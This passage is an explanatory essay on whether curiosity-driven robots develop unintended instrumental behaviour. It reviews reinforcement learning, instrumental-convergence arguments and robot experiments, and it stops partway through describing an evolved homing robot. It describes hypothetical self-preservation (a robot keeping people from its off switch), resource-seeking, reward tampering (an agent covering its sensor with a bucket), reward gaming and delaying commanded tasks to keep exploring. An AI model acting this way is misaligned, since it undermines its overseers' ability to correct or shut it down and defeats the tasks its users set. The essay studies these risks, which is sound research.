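# Do intrinsically motivated robots develop unintended instrumental behaviours?

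## Intrinsic drives, instrumental behaviour and how to recognise it

An intrinsically motivated robot can learn without being set a task, because it computes a reward from its own experience. The reward may be for meeting something new, getting better at predicting its surroundings, or gaining control over them. Roboticists build such robots, both physical and simulated, because a robot that practises on its own may acquire skills that its users will want later. The question is whether it also acquires behaviour that nobody wanted, such as seeking energy and resources, protecting itself, or tampering with its own reward, because that behaviour brings in more reward.

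A laboratory offers a robot only a few things to learn, so the skills it picks up will probably match what people later ask of it. A home offers far more. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) says that a robot guided by intrinsic motivation alone might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room. Curiosity alone would explain these practical problems. The theoretical worry is that almost any goal, including curiosity, gives a capable agent a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. A robot that had learned to keep people away from its off switch would be a much more serious problem than one that wandered into the wrong bedroom.

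### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these robots use reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. At each step the robot is in some state (its position, its battery level, what its camera shows) and takes an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The policy is the rule that links states to actions. The robot learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over time.

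Future reward usually counts for less than immediate reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and the agent tries to maximise

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_1$ is the reward at the next step, $R_2$ the reward at the step after, and so on.

Maximising this sum can lead a robot to maintain itself, even though no term in the sum represents survival and charging earns no points. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step of work and has just enough charge left for either one more step or a slow drive to the charger. If it works, it earns 1 point and then stops for good. If it drives, it earns nothing for five steps and then works for ten, ignoring anything that happens later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving to the charger is worth about 3.8 points, so the robot does better to charge. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the drive is worth only about 0.06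 points, so the robot does better to work until its battery is empty. The two options are worth the same when $\gamma$ is roughly 0.76.

The result also depends on what happens after the battery dies. If someone always returns the flat robot at once, fully charged, then working until the last step is worth about 6.9 points at $\gamma = 0.9$, and driving to the charger wastes time. Many experiments include a similar reset, which returns the agent to its starting state after it dies or its trial ends.

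### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a reward for an outcome that the designer chose, such as scoring points in a game or moving a robot arm to its target. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic motivations by their function. Extrinsic motivations help animals obtain material resources and robots achieve their users' goals, which benefits them or their users immediately. Intrinsic motivations lead animals and robots to acquire knowledge and skills that become beneficial when they use them later.

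A signal can therefore come from inside the robot without being intrinsic. For example, a signal that grows stronger as the battery runs down tracks a resource, much as hunger does. It is a need the designer built in, so a robot that recharges because of it is behaving as the designer intended.

An engineer might give up direct control of the reward because a robot acting at random would almost never earn it. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment by Forestier and colleagues in which a humanoid robot sat among several objects, with a ball out of reach. Pushing a joystick moved a toy crane, and the crane could push the ball. If the robot had been rewarded only for moving the ball, random arm movements would almost never have produced a reward. The researchers instead let the robot set its own goals and spend its time on those where it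 was improving fastest. It started with its own hand, came upon the joystick as a side effect, practised using it, found that it moved the crane, and learned to move the ball within a few hours.

Four intrinsic rewards matter most for what follows. Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent according to how wrong its prediction of the next observation was. Learning progress rewards it according to how fast that error is falling, so the valuable patterns, according to *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), are neither random nor trivial. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) interprets as keeping options open. Surprise minimisation, the reverse of prediction-error curiosity, rewards the agent for reaching familiar, predictable states. Researchers classify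 intrinsic rewards in different ways. For instance, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) sorts the methods into curiosity, entropy and competency, but only as an organising device.

How long a drive lasts will matter for telling explanations apart. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, but Baldassarre points out that curiosity about a particular thing tends to go away for good once the agent has learned it. Empowerment need not fade like this, because it depends on the agent's actions and environment, not on what the agent knows. Both kinds of drive can also leave an agent stuck. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents driven by prediction error can end up watching a source of noise, while empowerment can hold an agent at a controllable object with many states, much as a computer game holds a person.

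### Why different goals might favour the same means

The thesis of instrumental convergence holds that very different final goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that allows someone to switch it off scores very badly by its own measure.

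*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the version of the thesis that later writers quote. It argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

The argument depends on conditions that a given robot may not meet. The agent needs a goal that extends into the future, since survival does not help with a goal that concerns only the present moment. It also needs some model of what helps to reach that goal. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such connections, and for that reason writes mainly about superintelligent ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes only minimal instrumental rationality, and experiments with simple robots could help settle how much competence the argument needs.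 The agent must also have the means to act. A robot arm bolted to a bench cannot fetch a new battery, and Bostrom accepts that agents that cannot easily acquire or use resources may find doing so not worth the effort.

Curiosity fits the first premise well. A robot that is off learns nothing, so any drive that values future exploration also gives value to whatever keeps exploration possible. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* describes an agent that seeks to move through as many future actions and states as it can. Food and other rewards are a means to this, because they keep the agent out of "absorbing states", where little or no choice of action remains. For a robot, a flat battery is such a state. *Artificial Agency Program* likewise predicts that curiosity will push an agent to expand its capabilities, because it may learn more if it can see and do more. Both papers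 argue from the definition of a drive, so they show what a robot would gain from such behaviour, but not whether any robot will develop it.

The main philosophical objection concerns that gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain means would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue those means. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set.

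The objection seems weaker for a robot with a single intrinsic reward, because no other value competes with that reward. It is as strong as before once a designer adds a task or a penalty for collisions or energy use. The environment also matters. A simulated agent with no battery has no use for a charger, so its failure to look for one is not evidence for or against the thesis.

### A test in four parts

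Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition of an instrumental goal that suits simple robots as well as hypothetical superintelligences. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn increases the reward it observes. They leave open whether acting on such a goal takes advanced causal reasoning. For present purposes the definition is too wide, since it also covers behaviour that the designer wanted, and it describes what would pay and not what an agent actually does. Four conditions narrow it down:

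1. The behaviour earns no reward itself.
2. It raises the reward that the agent does receive.
3. It changes sensibly when circumstances change.
4. The designer did not intend it.

The first condition can be checked by reading the reward function, but this takes care when rewards are intrinsic. A curious robot earns reward for anything it has not yet learned, so its first visits to a charger are rewarded in themselves. In the experiment by Forestier and colleagues, practising with the joystick produced learning progress, which was directly rewarded, so the practice fails the first condition. Pushing the joystick later to move the ball comes closer to meeting the conditions, but it fails the fourth because the researchers had arranged the objects so that one could serve as a tool for another.

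Empowerment raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that power-seeking can arise from the drive itself, not only as a means to some other reward. Such behaviour fails the first condition but could be just as harmful as behaviour that meets it.

An experimenter can test the second condition by blocking the behaviour and seeing whether total reward falls. Testing the third requires changing something that should affect the behaviour and, separately, something that should not. The fourth is the least clear-cut because it depends on what the designers expected, which they seldom write down beforehand. Designers who put a battery in a robot and a charger in its arena, for example, presumably have some idea of what might happen.

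These conditions distinguish instrumental behaviour from similar phenomena. A designed-in need fails the first and fourth conditions. An accidental side effect fails the second or, if it happens to raise reward, the third. Reward exploitation, which means collecting reward in a way the designer did not want without tampering with the reward mechanism, fails the first because the unwanted behaviour is directly rewarded. Thorstad describes a system that had to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top when the system let go, and it learned to stand the red brick on end.

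Reward tampering can meet all four conditions. It is the special case in which the agent changes the reward mechanism, or the mechanism's inputs, so that the mechanism outputs more reward. Everitt and colleagues treat these two targets separately and exclude behaviour that only games the reward function. In another of Thorstad's examples, an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad groups this with the bricks as a badly specified reward, but by Everitt and colleagues' standard it is reward tampering, because the bucket left the tomatoes dry and changed only the mechanism's inputs.

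### A robot at its charger

If a household robot learns from prediction-error curiosity and its owners find it at the charger most evenings, at least five explanations fit that observation.

| Explanation | What brings the robot to the charger | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed-in need | A low-charge signal or docking routine in its code | It docks at a fixed charge level, even when nothing in the house is left to learn |
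| Accidental side effect | The charger stands in a corridor that the robot uses anyway | Visits have no relation to charge and go on after someone unplugs the charger |
| Reward exploitation | An irregular flicker in the charger's light keeps prediction error high | Visits stop when someone covers the light |
| Reward tampering | Docking disturbs the camera signal, and the robot has learned to trigger this | A second camera records nothing unusual while the robot's reward climbs |
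| Instrumental behaviour | Charge allows more exploring | Visits follow the charge level and move to another charger when the first stops working |

Unplugging the charger is the most useful first step, because it separates explanations that involve power from those that involve the charger's location. If a robot keeps returning long after it has had time to notice that the charger is dead, it is probably returning for some reason other than power.

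Instrumental charging is harder to tell apart from a designed-in need, because both depend on the battery level and both become rarer if the owners fit a larger battery. Reading the code helps, but only if the reader checks all of it, since a docking routine may sit in low-level software separate from the learning algorithm. Baldassarre's observation about timing offers a second check. Once the robot can predict everything in the house, exploring brings almost no reward, so there is little reason to charge in order to explore. A hunger-like signal would still send the robot back to the charger.

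Blocking the behaviour is an imperfect test of whether it is instrumental. If the owners fence off the charger for a week and total reward drops, that supports the instrumental reading. But the robot can also explore the new fence, so its reward may well rise for the first day or two.

### Three sources of instrumental behaviour

One way a robot can come to behave like this is through selection over generations. An evolutionary algorithm tries out many controllers, keeps those that score best and varies them at random. If some controllers happen to turn towards the charger when the battery is low, their robots explore for longer and score higher. Charging then spreads through the population, although no single robot has learned anything. The first condition needs checking here, because an experimenter who scores controllers by how long they keep running has rewarded survival directly.

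A second route is learning within one lifetime. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly estimate the value of a state, meaning the total discounted reward likely to follow it, and these estimates spread backwards from rewarding states to the states that lead to them. A charger that gives no reward itself can gain a high value this way, but only after the robot has run low, recharged and gone on exploring, probably many times. A robot cannot learn this way to avoid an accident that breaks it beyond repair the first time, such as a fall down the stairs.

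The third is explicit planning, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to compare possible courses of action before taking any of them. It could therefore head for a charger it has never used if the model predicts the benefit. The arguments for instrumental convergence fit this kind of agent best; Omohundro assumes a system with at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

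The three routes differ in how quickly behaviour adjusts, which affects the third condition of the test. Experiments on rats show the difference between two of them. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after eating the pellets, with no lever present. When the lever came back, now disconnected from the dispenser, those rats pressed it less than the others from the start. The usual interpretation, which some psychologists dispute, is that they had combined the knowledge that the lever brings pellets with the knowledge that the pellets bring sickness. Adams reported the following year that this held for rats trained with 100 rewarded presses, but that rats trained with 500 went on pressing.

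A robot that plans should stop visiting the charger as soon as its model is updated to show that the charger is dead. One that relies on stored values needs fresh experience of the dead charger first, and an evolved controller that cannot learn may not adjust until later generations. If the visits continue for an hour after the charger is unplugged, an experimenter could easily mistake a well-practised instrumental habit for a side effect of the room's layout.

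## What robots driven by curiosity and learning progress have done

Researchers have usually given curious robots toys to explore rather than chargers to find. With little or no task to perform, these robots have learned to bite, push, lift, balance and walk. Whether any of this counts as instrumental behaviour depends on what the robots were rewarded for. Most of the experiments rewarded prediction error, learning progress or a closely related measure.

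### Prediction error and learning progress

A curious robot has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action. Let $\hat{\phi}_{t+1}$ stand for the predicted features of the next observation (a list of numbers summarising the sensor readings) and $\phi_{t+1}$ for the features that the robot then observes. Prediction-error curiosity pays the squared gap between them:

$$r_t^{\text{error}} = \lVert \hat{\phi}_{t+1} - \phi_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

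If the robot predicts that a push will leave a toy 0.5 metres away and the toy stops 0.8 metres away, the prediction error is 0.3 and the reward is that error squared, 0.09.

Learning progress pays for the fall in this error:

$$r_t^{\text{progress}} = \bar{e}_{t-\tau} - \bar{e}_t$$

Here $\bar{e}_t$ is the average squared error over a recent window, and $\bar{e}_{t-\tau}$ is the same average $\tau$ steps earlier. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) typically averaged about 25 errors and compared averages 15 steps apart. Without averaging, one lucky guess about random noise would look like progress.

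Suppose a robot can attend to a blank wall, a screen of random noise or a toy that it is learning to grasp.

| Object of attention | Earlier average error | Current average error | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Graspable toy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When the robot is rewarded for prediction error, it keeps choosing the noise because the error there never falls. When it is rewarded for learning progress, it chooses the toy. Once the error for the toy levels off, at 0.05 for example, the toy gives no more reward than the noise does, and the robot has to look for something else.

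Noise can also come from physical interactions. Oudeyer and colleagues warned that a robot seeking prediction error might settle into driving fast into a wall, which would be close to the opposite of self-protection. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and of the wall.

### The Playground Experiment

Measuring progress is harder than it looks in the table, because a robot moves between activities. Suppose it watches the noise and then turns to the wall. Its error drops from 0.9 to 0.02, an apparent gain of 0.88, although it has learned nothing. The gain from the toy, where it is learning, is only 0.2. This allows a form of reward exploitation. Oudeyer and colleagues pointed out that a robot rewarded for such drops would seek out sudden shifts between activities instead of working at any of them.

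Their solution, which they called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares like with like:

1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers recording what it sensed, what it did and what happened next. At the start, all experiences belong to a single region.
2. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the program cuts it in two. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
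3. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors, so the robot can compare its recent attempts at biting with its earlier attempts at biting.
4. To choose an action, the robot draws up a list of candidates, finds the region that each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has shown the most progress. Some of the time, typically 35 per cent, it acts at random instead.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried this on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacted to sounds. Some sounds made the toy move at random, so the robot could never predict its distance. Others made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. A middle range made the toy stand still, so its distance depended on how the robot drove, which was harder to learn but possible. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump, then moved on to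 the sounds that held it still. It rarely made the sounds that produced random movement. Across 100 repetitions, it learned the harder relationship about 2.6 times faster than a robot choosing actions at random.

The Playground Experiment placed a physical robot, Sony's dog-shaped AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to bash. The robot could not walk, but it could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite. Two numbers set the direction of the head, two set the strength and angle of the bash, and one set the depth of the crouch. Its three yes-or-no sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging.

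Nobody told the robot how these fitted together. For example, it had to find out that a bash registers only if the robot's head faces the toy, because the sensor that detects swinging is on the head. Random actions almost never achieved anything.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, the robot began by acting at random. It then stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head. Next it bit in all directions, whether or not there was anything to bite, and after that it bashed just as indiscriminately. It went back to looking, this time around one toy, which came in and out of view as the head moved. After that it started biting the toy it could bite, and later bashing the toy it could bash. This order makes sense if simpler skills offer progress sooner, because two numbers control looking, three control biting and four control bashing.

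Several runs with the real robot gave similar patterns that differed in detail. Each run took most of a day, so the team built a computer model of the set-up from several thousand recorded actions and ran the algorithm on it 200 times. Of these runs, 34 per cent showed a full sequence in which looking came first, undirected biting came before directed biting, and undirected bashing came before directed bashing. Every run reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78 per cent reached one of successful bashing. In one run the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, and in another it was bashing the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else.

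*What do we learn about development from baby robots?* (Oudeyer, 2015) describes a version with a second robot that responded to sounds. The learner often moved its legs first, then grasped an object with its mouth, and ended up exploring vocal exchanges with the other robot. The simpler explanation for these exchanges is that the replies were a good source of learning progress, though someone watching might think the learner was trying to gain influence over its companion.

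The biting and bashing were unprogrammed, but they were not instrumental, because practising them earned the reward directly. Instrumental behaviour was almost impossible in the 2007 experiment. To keep the results easy to interpret, Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot consider only the reward from its next action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. Even with a charger in reach, such a robot would have had no reason to spend an unrewarding minute driving to it. They also waited for the toys to come to rest before each new action, so an action could teach the robot something useful but could not change the world in a way that made later actions more rewarding.

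### Robots that could plan ahead

*Intrinsically motivated model learning for developing curious robots* (Hester and Stone, 2015) presents TEXPLORE-VANIR, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan several steps ahead instead of only one. An agent can therefore go through some uninteresting steps to reach an interesting state. Press coverage, such as UT Austin's *Scientists Imbue Robots with Curiosity*, spells the name TEXPLORE-VENIR.

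The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random part of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward has two parts:

$$r(s,a) = v\,D(s,a) + n\,\delta(s,a)$$

$D$ measures how much the trees disagree about the result of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ is the distance from $s$ to the nearest state in which the agent has already tried $a$. The designers set the weights $v$ and $n$. Disagreement is useful because, unlike prediction error, it can be zero for a random outcome. If all the trees predict that a coin will land heads half the time, they agree, so the agent gets no disagreement reward for tossing it, even though nobody can predict the next toss.

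Hester and Stone first tested the algorithm in a simulated series of rooms. To leave a room, the agent had to find and press a lock, and in some rooms it first had to pick up a key. Over 1,000 steps with no task, the agent tried pressing the keys, then the locks, then the doors. It kept going back to the locks, which were the hardest objects to understand. In a separate phase of 3,000 steps, it earned 10 points for each move to a new room instead of intrinsic reward. It scored more than agents that had explored in other ways, but far less than perfect play would have earned.

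Collecting keys is about as close as these experiments come to gathering resources. In the phase with points, a key earned nothing itself but led to reward, so collecting keys meets the first two conditions for unintended instrumental behaviour. It fails the fourth because the designers put the keys there for that purpose. In the phase without points, the keys were interesting in themselves, so the agent may have collected them for their own sake. A better example would be an agent that already knew all about keys and kept collecting them only to reach unexplored rooms. Hester and Stone counted where the agent used the press action, but those counts can't be used to tell whether it wanted to reach new rooms or was interested in the keys themselves.

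They then tried the algorithm on a seated Nao, a small humanoid robot. It could move only the two joints of its right shoulder, by 8 degrees at a time, and could reach a button on its right foot and a cymbal. The experimenters had taped a pink square to its hand. The robot sensed its joint angles, the position of its hand, the amount of pink in its camera image, the state of the button and the loudness of sound at its microphone.

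Each trial began with 400 steps of exploration, a little over two minutes at three steps a second. The curious robot pressed the button in 7 of 13 trials and brought nearly twice as much pink into view as a robot that moved at random, which never pressed the button. The experimenters then gave the curious robot tasks of 200 steps each. It did better than the random explorer at showing pink to the camera and at pressing the button, but in every trial its hand eventually slipped off the button. When the task was to make noise, it learned to hit the cymbal in only one of five trials.

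This robot had the kind of foresight that arguments for instrumental convergence depend on, but very few ways to use it. Its inputs did not include the battery, and it could not have left its seat to recharge.

### Gathering, balancing and playing in simulation

Simulated robots can run for far longer, and some of them have done things that look more like the behaviours in question.

One example is gathering. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated sphere with a camera in a square room, 10 metres on each side, with up to two objects. The sphere could move, turn, and apply forces to any visible object within 2 metres. One neural network, the world-model, learned to predict the dynamics of the room; in one version, it inferred an action from the images before and after it. Another, the self-model, learned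 to predict the world-model's errors over the next several steps. The agent favoured actions for which the self-model predicted large errors.

The agent first learned how its own movements changed what it saw. As those changes became predictable, it began to pay attention to objects and eventually to gather them. Playing with objects was rewarded directly because they still produced prediction errors, though to an observer the gathering could look like acquiring resources. Keeping objects nearby for later might still be partly instrumental, and an experimenter could check by adding objects that the agent has already learned to predict. If it gathered those as well, for instance to knock them against newer ones, curiosity about the objects themselves would no longer be a good explanation.

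A clearer case involves balance. Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained a simulated robot arm and a simulated humanoid with a system called SelMo. Its reward was a version of prediction error:

$$r = \tanh\left(\eta\,(\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1})^2\right)$$

Here $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, $s_{t+1}$ is the actual one, and $\eta$ is a scaling factor set to 10. The $\tanh$ keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so no step could give the robot a negative reward. Each robot trained for 100,000 episodes.

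The arm had two cubes in a bin with sloping sides. It soon learned to push the cubes up the slopes, which made them easier to pick up, and after about 25,000 episodes it could lift one without using the slopes. From about 40,000 episodes, it deliberately took cubes out of its workspace. Later it balanced them on their edges and corners, and eventually it tried moving both at once. The researchers also saved copies of the robot's policy during training. With help from copies saved in the middle and later periods, a new policy learned to lift the red cube about as fast as it did with rewards designed by hand for that task.

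The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning not to fall. The simulation ended an episode as soon as the robot leaned more than 15 degrees from upright at the hip, and otherwise let it run for 200 steps. Falling at step 20 therefore limited the robot to at most 20 points out of a possible 200. Groth and colleagues describe avoiding falls as a by-product of curiosity that others had already seen in curious agents playing video games. After those episodes, the humanoid learned to stumble forwards and backwards, swing its arms to take bigger steps, and balance on one foot. It also learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which let it learn to sit down without exceeding the 15-degree limit.

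Balancing satisfies more of the four conditions than anything else these robots did. Staying upright earned no reward directly, but it raised total reward by prolonging the episode. Standing also allows more kinds of movement, so some of the benefit may have come from new things to predict. If a humanoid balanced less when trained in a simulation that continued after falls, that would suggest the longer episodes had been the reason. But the behaviour was hardly unintended. The designers had written a rule that ended the episode, and so the reward, when the robot fell, and they called the result unsurprising.

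*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) combined curiosity with tasks. The simulated robot looked like a small truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Each command it received combined a verb, a colour and an object, such as to push the red pillar forward. Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60 and faced the other 120 only in tests.

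The robot earned a reward for carrying out the command, along with intrinsic rewards for curiosity and for varied movement. The curiosity reward, which is related to prediction error, measured how much an observation changed the robot's internal estimate of its situation. After 60,000 epochs of training, ten robots with different random seeds succeeded at the unlearned commands 85.1 per cent of the time on average, against 41 per cent for robots without curiosity. Robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent after twice as much training, so curiosity mainly made learning faster. Vocabulary size also made a large difference, and the success rate on unlearned commands fell to 29 per cent with four verbs, four colours and three objects.

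The rules of this experiment created a possible conflict between obeying and exploring, which the researchers did not set out to study. An episode lasted 30 steps but ended early if the robot did what it had been told, so obeying cut off further curiosity reward. A robot that valued exploring highly enough would have had a reason to put off the task. Midway through training, the robots often played without achieving their goals, but this is weak evidence of delay because a robot that had not yet mastered the task would behave in much the same way. By the end of training they carried out commands quickly, which suggests that any incentive to delay was too small to matter.

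### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

None of these teams was looking for instrumental behaviour. They counted bites, button presses, lifted cubes and completed commands, and they measured how well the models predicted. Their set-ups also gave the robots few opportunities to do anything else.

| Robot | Freedom to act | Source of power | Resets | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO on its play mat (Oudeyer and colleagues) | Turn head, bash, bite | Battery charge not sensed; no way to reach a charger | Toys came to rest after every action | Most of a day per run |
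| Seated Nao (Hester and Stone) | Two shoulder joints | Battery charge not sensed; no way to reach a charger | New trial after exploration and tasks | 400 steps of exploration, then 200 per task |
| Simulated sphere (Haber and colleagues) | Move, turn, push nearby objects | No need for power | New scene every 8,192 to 32,768 steps | About 200,000 steps |
| Simulated arm and humanoid (Groth and colleagues) | Arm and gripper; whole body | No need for power | Every 20 seconds (arm) or 10 seconds (humanoid) at most | 100,000 episodes |
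| Simulated crane robot (Tinker and colleagues) | Drive, turn, move arm | No need for power | Every 30 steps at most | 60,000 epochs |

People had to keep the two physical robots powered. The simulated robots could not run out of power, so they had no use for a charger. Frequent resets also limited what the simulated robots could gain by planning ahead. The humanoid may have had up to eleven and a half days of simulated experience in total, but none of its plans could benefit it more than 10 seconds into the future.

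Limited senses are a further obstacle. Schillaci (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation and episodic memories*, notes that studies of how robots learn to control complicated limbs often over-simplify what the robot can sense, sometimes to no more than the coordinates of its hand. A robot that senses only those coordinates cannot learn to act differently when its battery is low, because it cannot sense the battery's charge. It would also have trouble discovering most kinds of reward tampering, such as covering a camera, because it has no camera.

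The 200 extra runs of the Playground Experiment add less evidence than their number suggests, because they took place in a model built from recorded actions, which cannot contain effects that nobody recorded. For example, if the real robot could have jammed its mouth sensor by biting at an odd angle but did not do so during the recording, the jam could not have appeared in any simulated run.

These results should change people's minds very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that curiosity leads capable robots to develop instrumental behaviour. Suppose also that, if this is true, a set-up like these would reveal the behaviour only 5 per cent of the time, and that if it is false the behaviour never appears. Seeing nothing in one experiment should then lower the estimate from 50 to about 49 per cent, and seeing nothing in five independent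 experiments should lower it to about 44 per cent. Seeing nothing in a single experiment that would reveal the behaviour 80 per cent of the time should lower it to about 17 per cent.

An experiment of that kind would need a robot that can sense its own charge, has a charger within reach, and stops for good or loses a lot of time when its battery is flat. The robot would also have to value rewards far enough in the future to make a trip to the charger worthwhile. Robots that learned to recharge themselves meet some of these requirements, but their designers often rewarded charging itself.

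The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that a designer cannot rule out unwanted behaviour by reading the reward function, even when that behaviour is unrelated to survival or resources. Curious robots regularly do things that nobody specifically programmed or rewarded, and repeated runs of the same algorithm can end in different behaviour. An engineer who knew only the reward formula could not have predicted that the arm would carry cubes out of its workspace, or when.

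### Unwanted exploration that serves no further end

When a household robot empties someone's bag out of curiosity, its reward comes directly from finding new things to see and handle, so emptying the bag is not a means to some other goal. Such behaviour needs much less intelligence than defending an off switch, so people may well encounter it sooner.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), who warned about robots searching bags, breaking objects and entering forbidden rooms, trace part of the trouble to the aim of open-ended learning. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* describes an idealised version with two phases. In the intrinsic phase, the robot explores on its own. In the extrinsic phase, it attempts tasks drawn at random from everything a user might ask for in that environment. The aim is to find the controller settings that give the best average performance in the extrinsic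 phase.

This aim does not account for damage done while exploring. A robot that smashes a vase and learns how pottery breaks loses nothing by this measure unless a later task involves the vase. The measure also treats all possible tasks as worth preparing for, so a robot could spend weeks mastering tasks that its owners will never ask it to do.

Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues propose tying a robot's exploration to what people want from it, which they call a purpose. The robot holds its own internal version of the purpose, called a desire. A desire does not depend on a particular place, so the robot has to translate it into concrete goals in each setting. If the purpose is to have fruit sorted into containers, the goal in one home might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, apples in a pot and pears on a plate. Curiosity still drives the learning, but the robot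 concentrates on whatever helps with the desire. A robot meant to sort fruit would practise with fruit and bowls, not with bags.

A purpose can also be a restriction, such as not hurting people or not breaking things. The designer builds in some desires as needs, and the robot acquires others by learning what its users want. Keeping the battery charged is one of the built-in needs, so a researcher would first have to switch it off to test whether such a robot charges itself as a means to other goals.

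The framework doesn't settle the hardest step, which is making sure that the robot's desire matches the person's purpose. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how a robot should choose between conflicting desires. For example, a curious robot with a low battery and fruit left to sort has reasons to explore, to recharge and to keep sorting. Their proposal also moves some of the risk from the reward to the robot's understanding of people. A robot that took "do not break things" to cover only things it had already seen broken would satisfy its desire even if it broke other things.

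People notice when a robot wanders off its task, and they think less of the robot for it. In *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020) began with a simple model of a robot that checks boxes for a user. The robot receives an intrinsic reward for looking into any box whose contents it does not know, a task reward for reporting on the box the user asked about, and a small penalty for each step. If the task reward is larger, the robot goes straight to the right box and reports back. If the intrinsic reward is larger, it looks into every box in the room before reporting. When the two are nearly equal and some actions take longer than others, it makes a few quick detours on the way.

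The researchers then filmed a small wheeled robot called Kuri acting out behaviour of this kind in a classroom, with eight boxes, a backpack and a rubbish bin for it to inspect. Across three online surveys, 264 participants watched the videos and rated the robots. They saw the off-task checks as signs of curiosity but rated a robot that made them as less competent. Competence ratings fell less when the robot explained or acknowledged the detour, though an explanation made up for only part of the drop.

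The raters watched short videos of a stranger's boxes, so the detours did not inconvenience them and the robot was not looking through their belongings. Owners might be less forgiving if the robot looked through their own backpack, with or without an explanation.

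## Robots that learned to return to a battery charger

The curious robots that played with toys had no way to respond to running out of power. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) gave a robot a battery that lasted about 20 seconds and a place to recharge it, and scored the robot by a rule that included neither. After ten days of artificial evolution, the robot was driving back to the charger just before its battery ran out. The experiment shows a physical robot seeking energy as a means to something else, but this robot was not driven by curiosity, so the result cannot settle what a curious robot would do.

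### Ten days in a dark room

The robot, a Khepera, was 55 mm across and weighed 70 g. It drove on two wheels around a 40 by 45 cm arena in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, and the floor beneath it was black. Whenever the robot drove onto the black patch, its battery instantly refilled. Floreano and Mondada simulated both the battery and the charger, and powered the robot through a cable. The robot's own battery ran for about 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, so using it would have stretched the experiment to about six years.

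A small neural network steered the robot. Its twelve inputs were eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor that distinguished black floor from grey, and a battery gauge. These fed five hidden units, which also received their own previous activity, and the hidden units set the speed of each wheel. The network could not learn, because its connections stayed fixed for as long as it controlled the robot. An evolutionary algorithm set the 102 numbers that defined it:

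1. A workstation ran 100 controllers, one after another, on the same robot. Each started with a full battery, enough for 50 steps of 380 milliseconds.
2. A controller's life ended when its battery ran out, or after 150 steps if it had kept itself charged.
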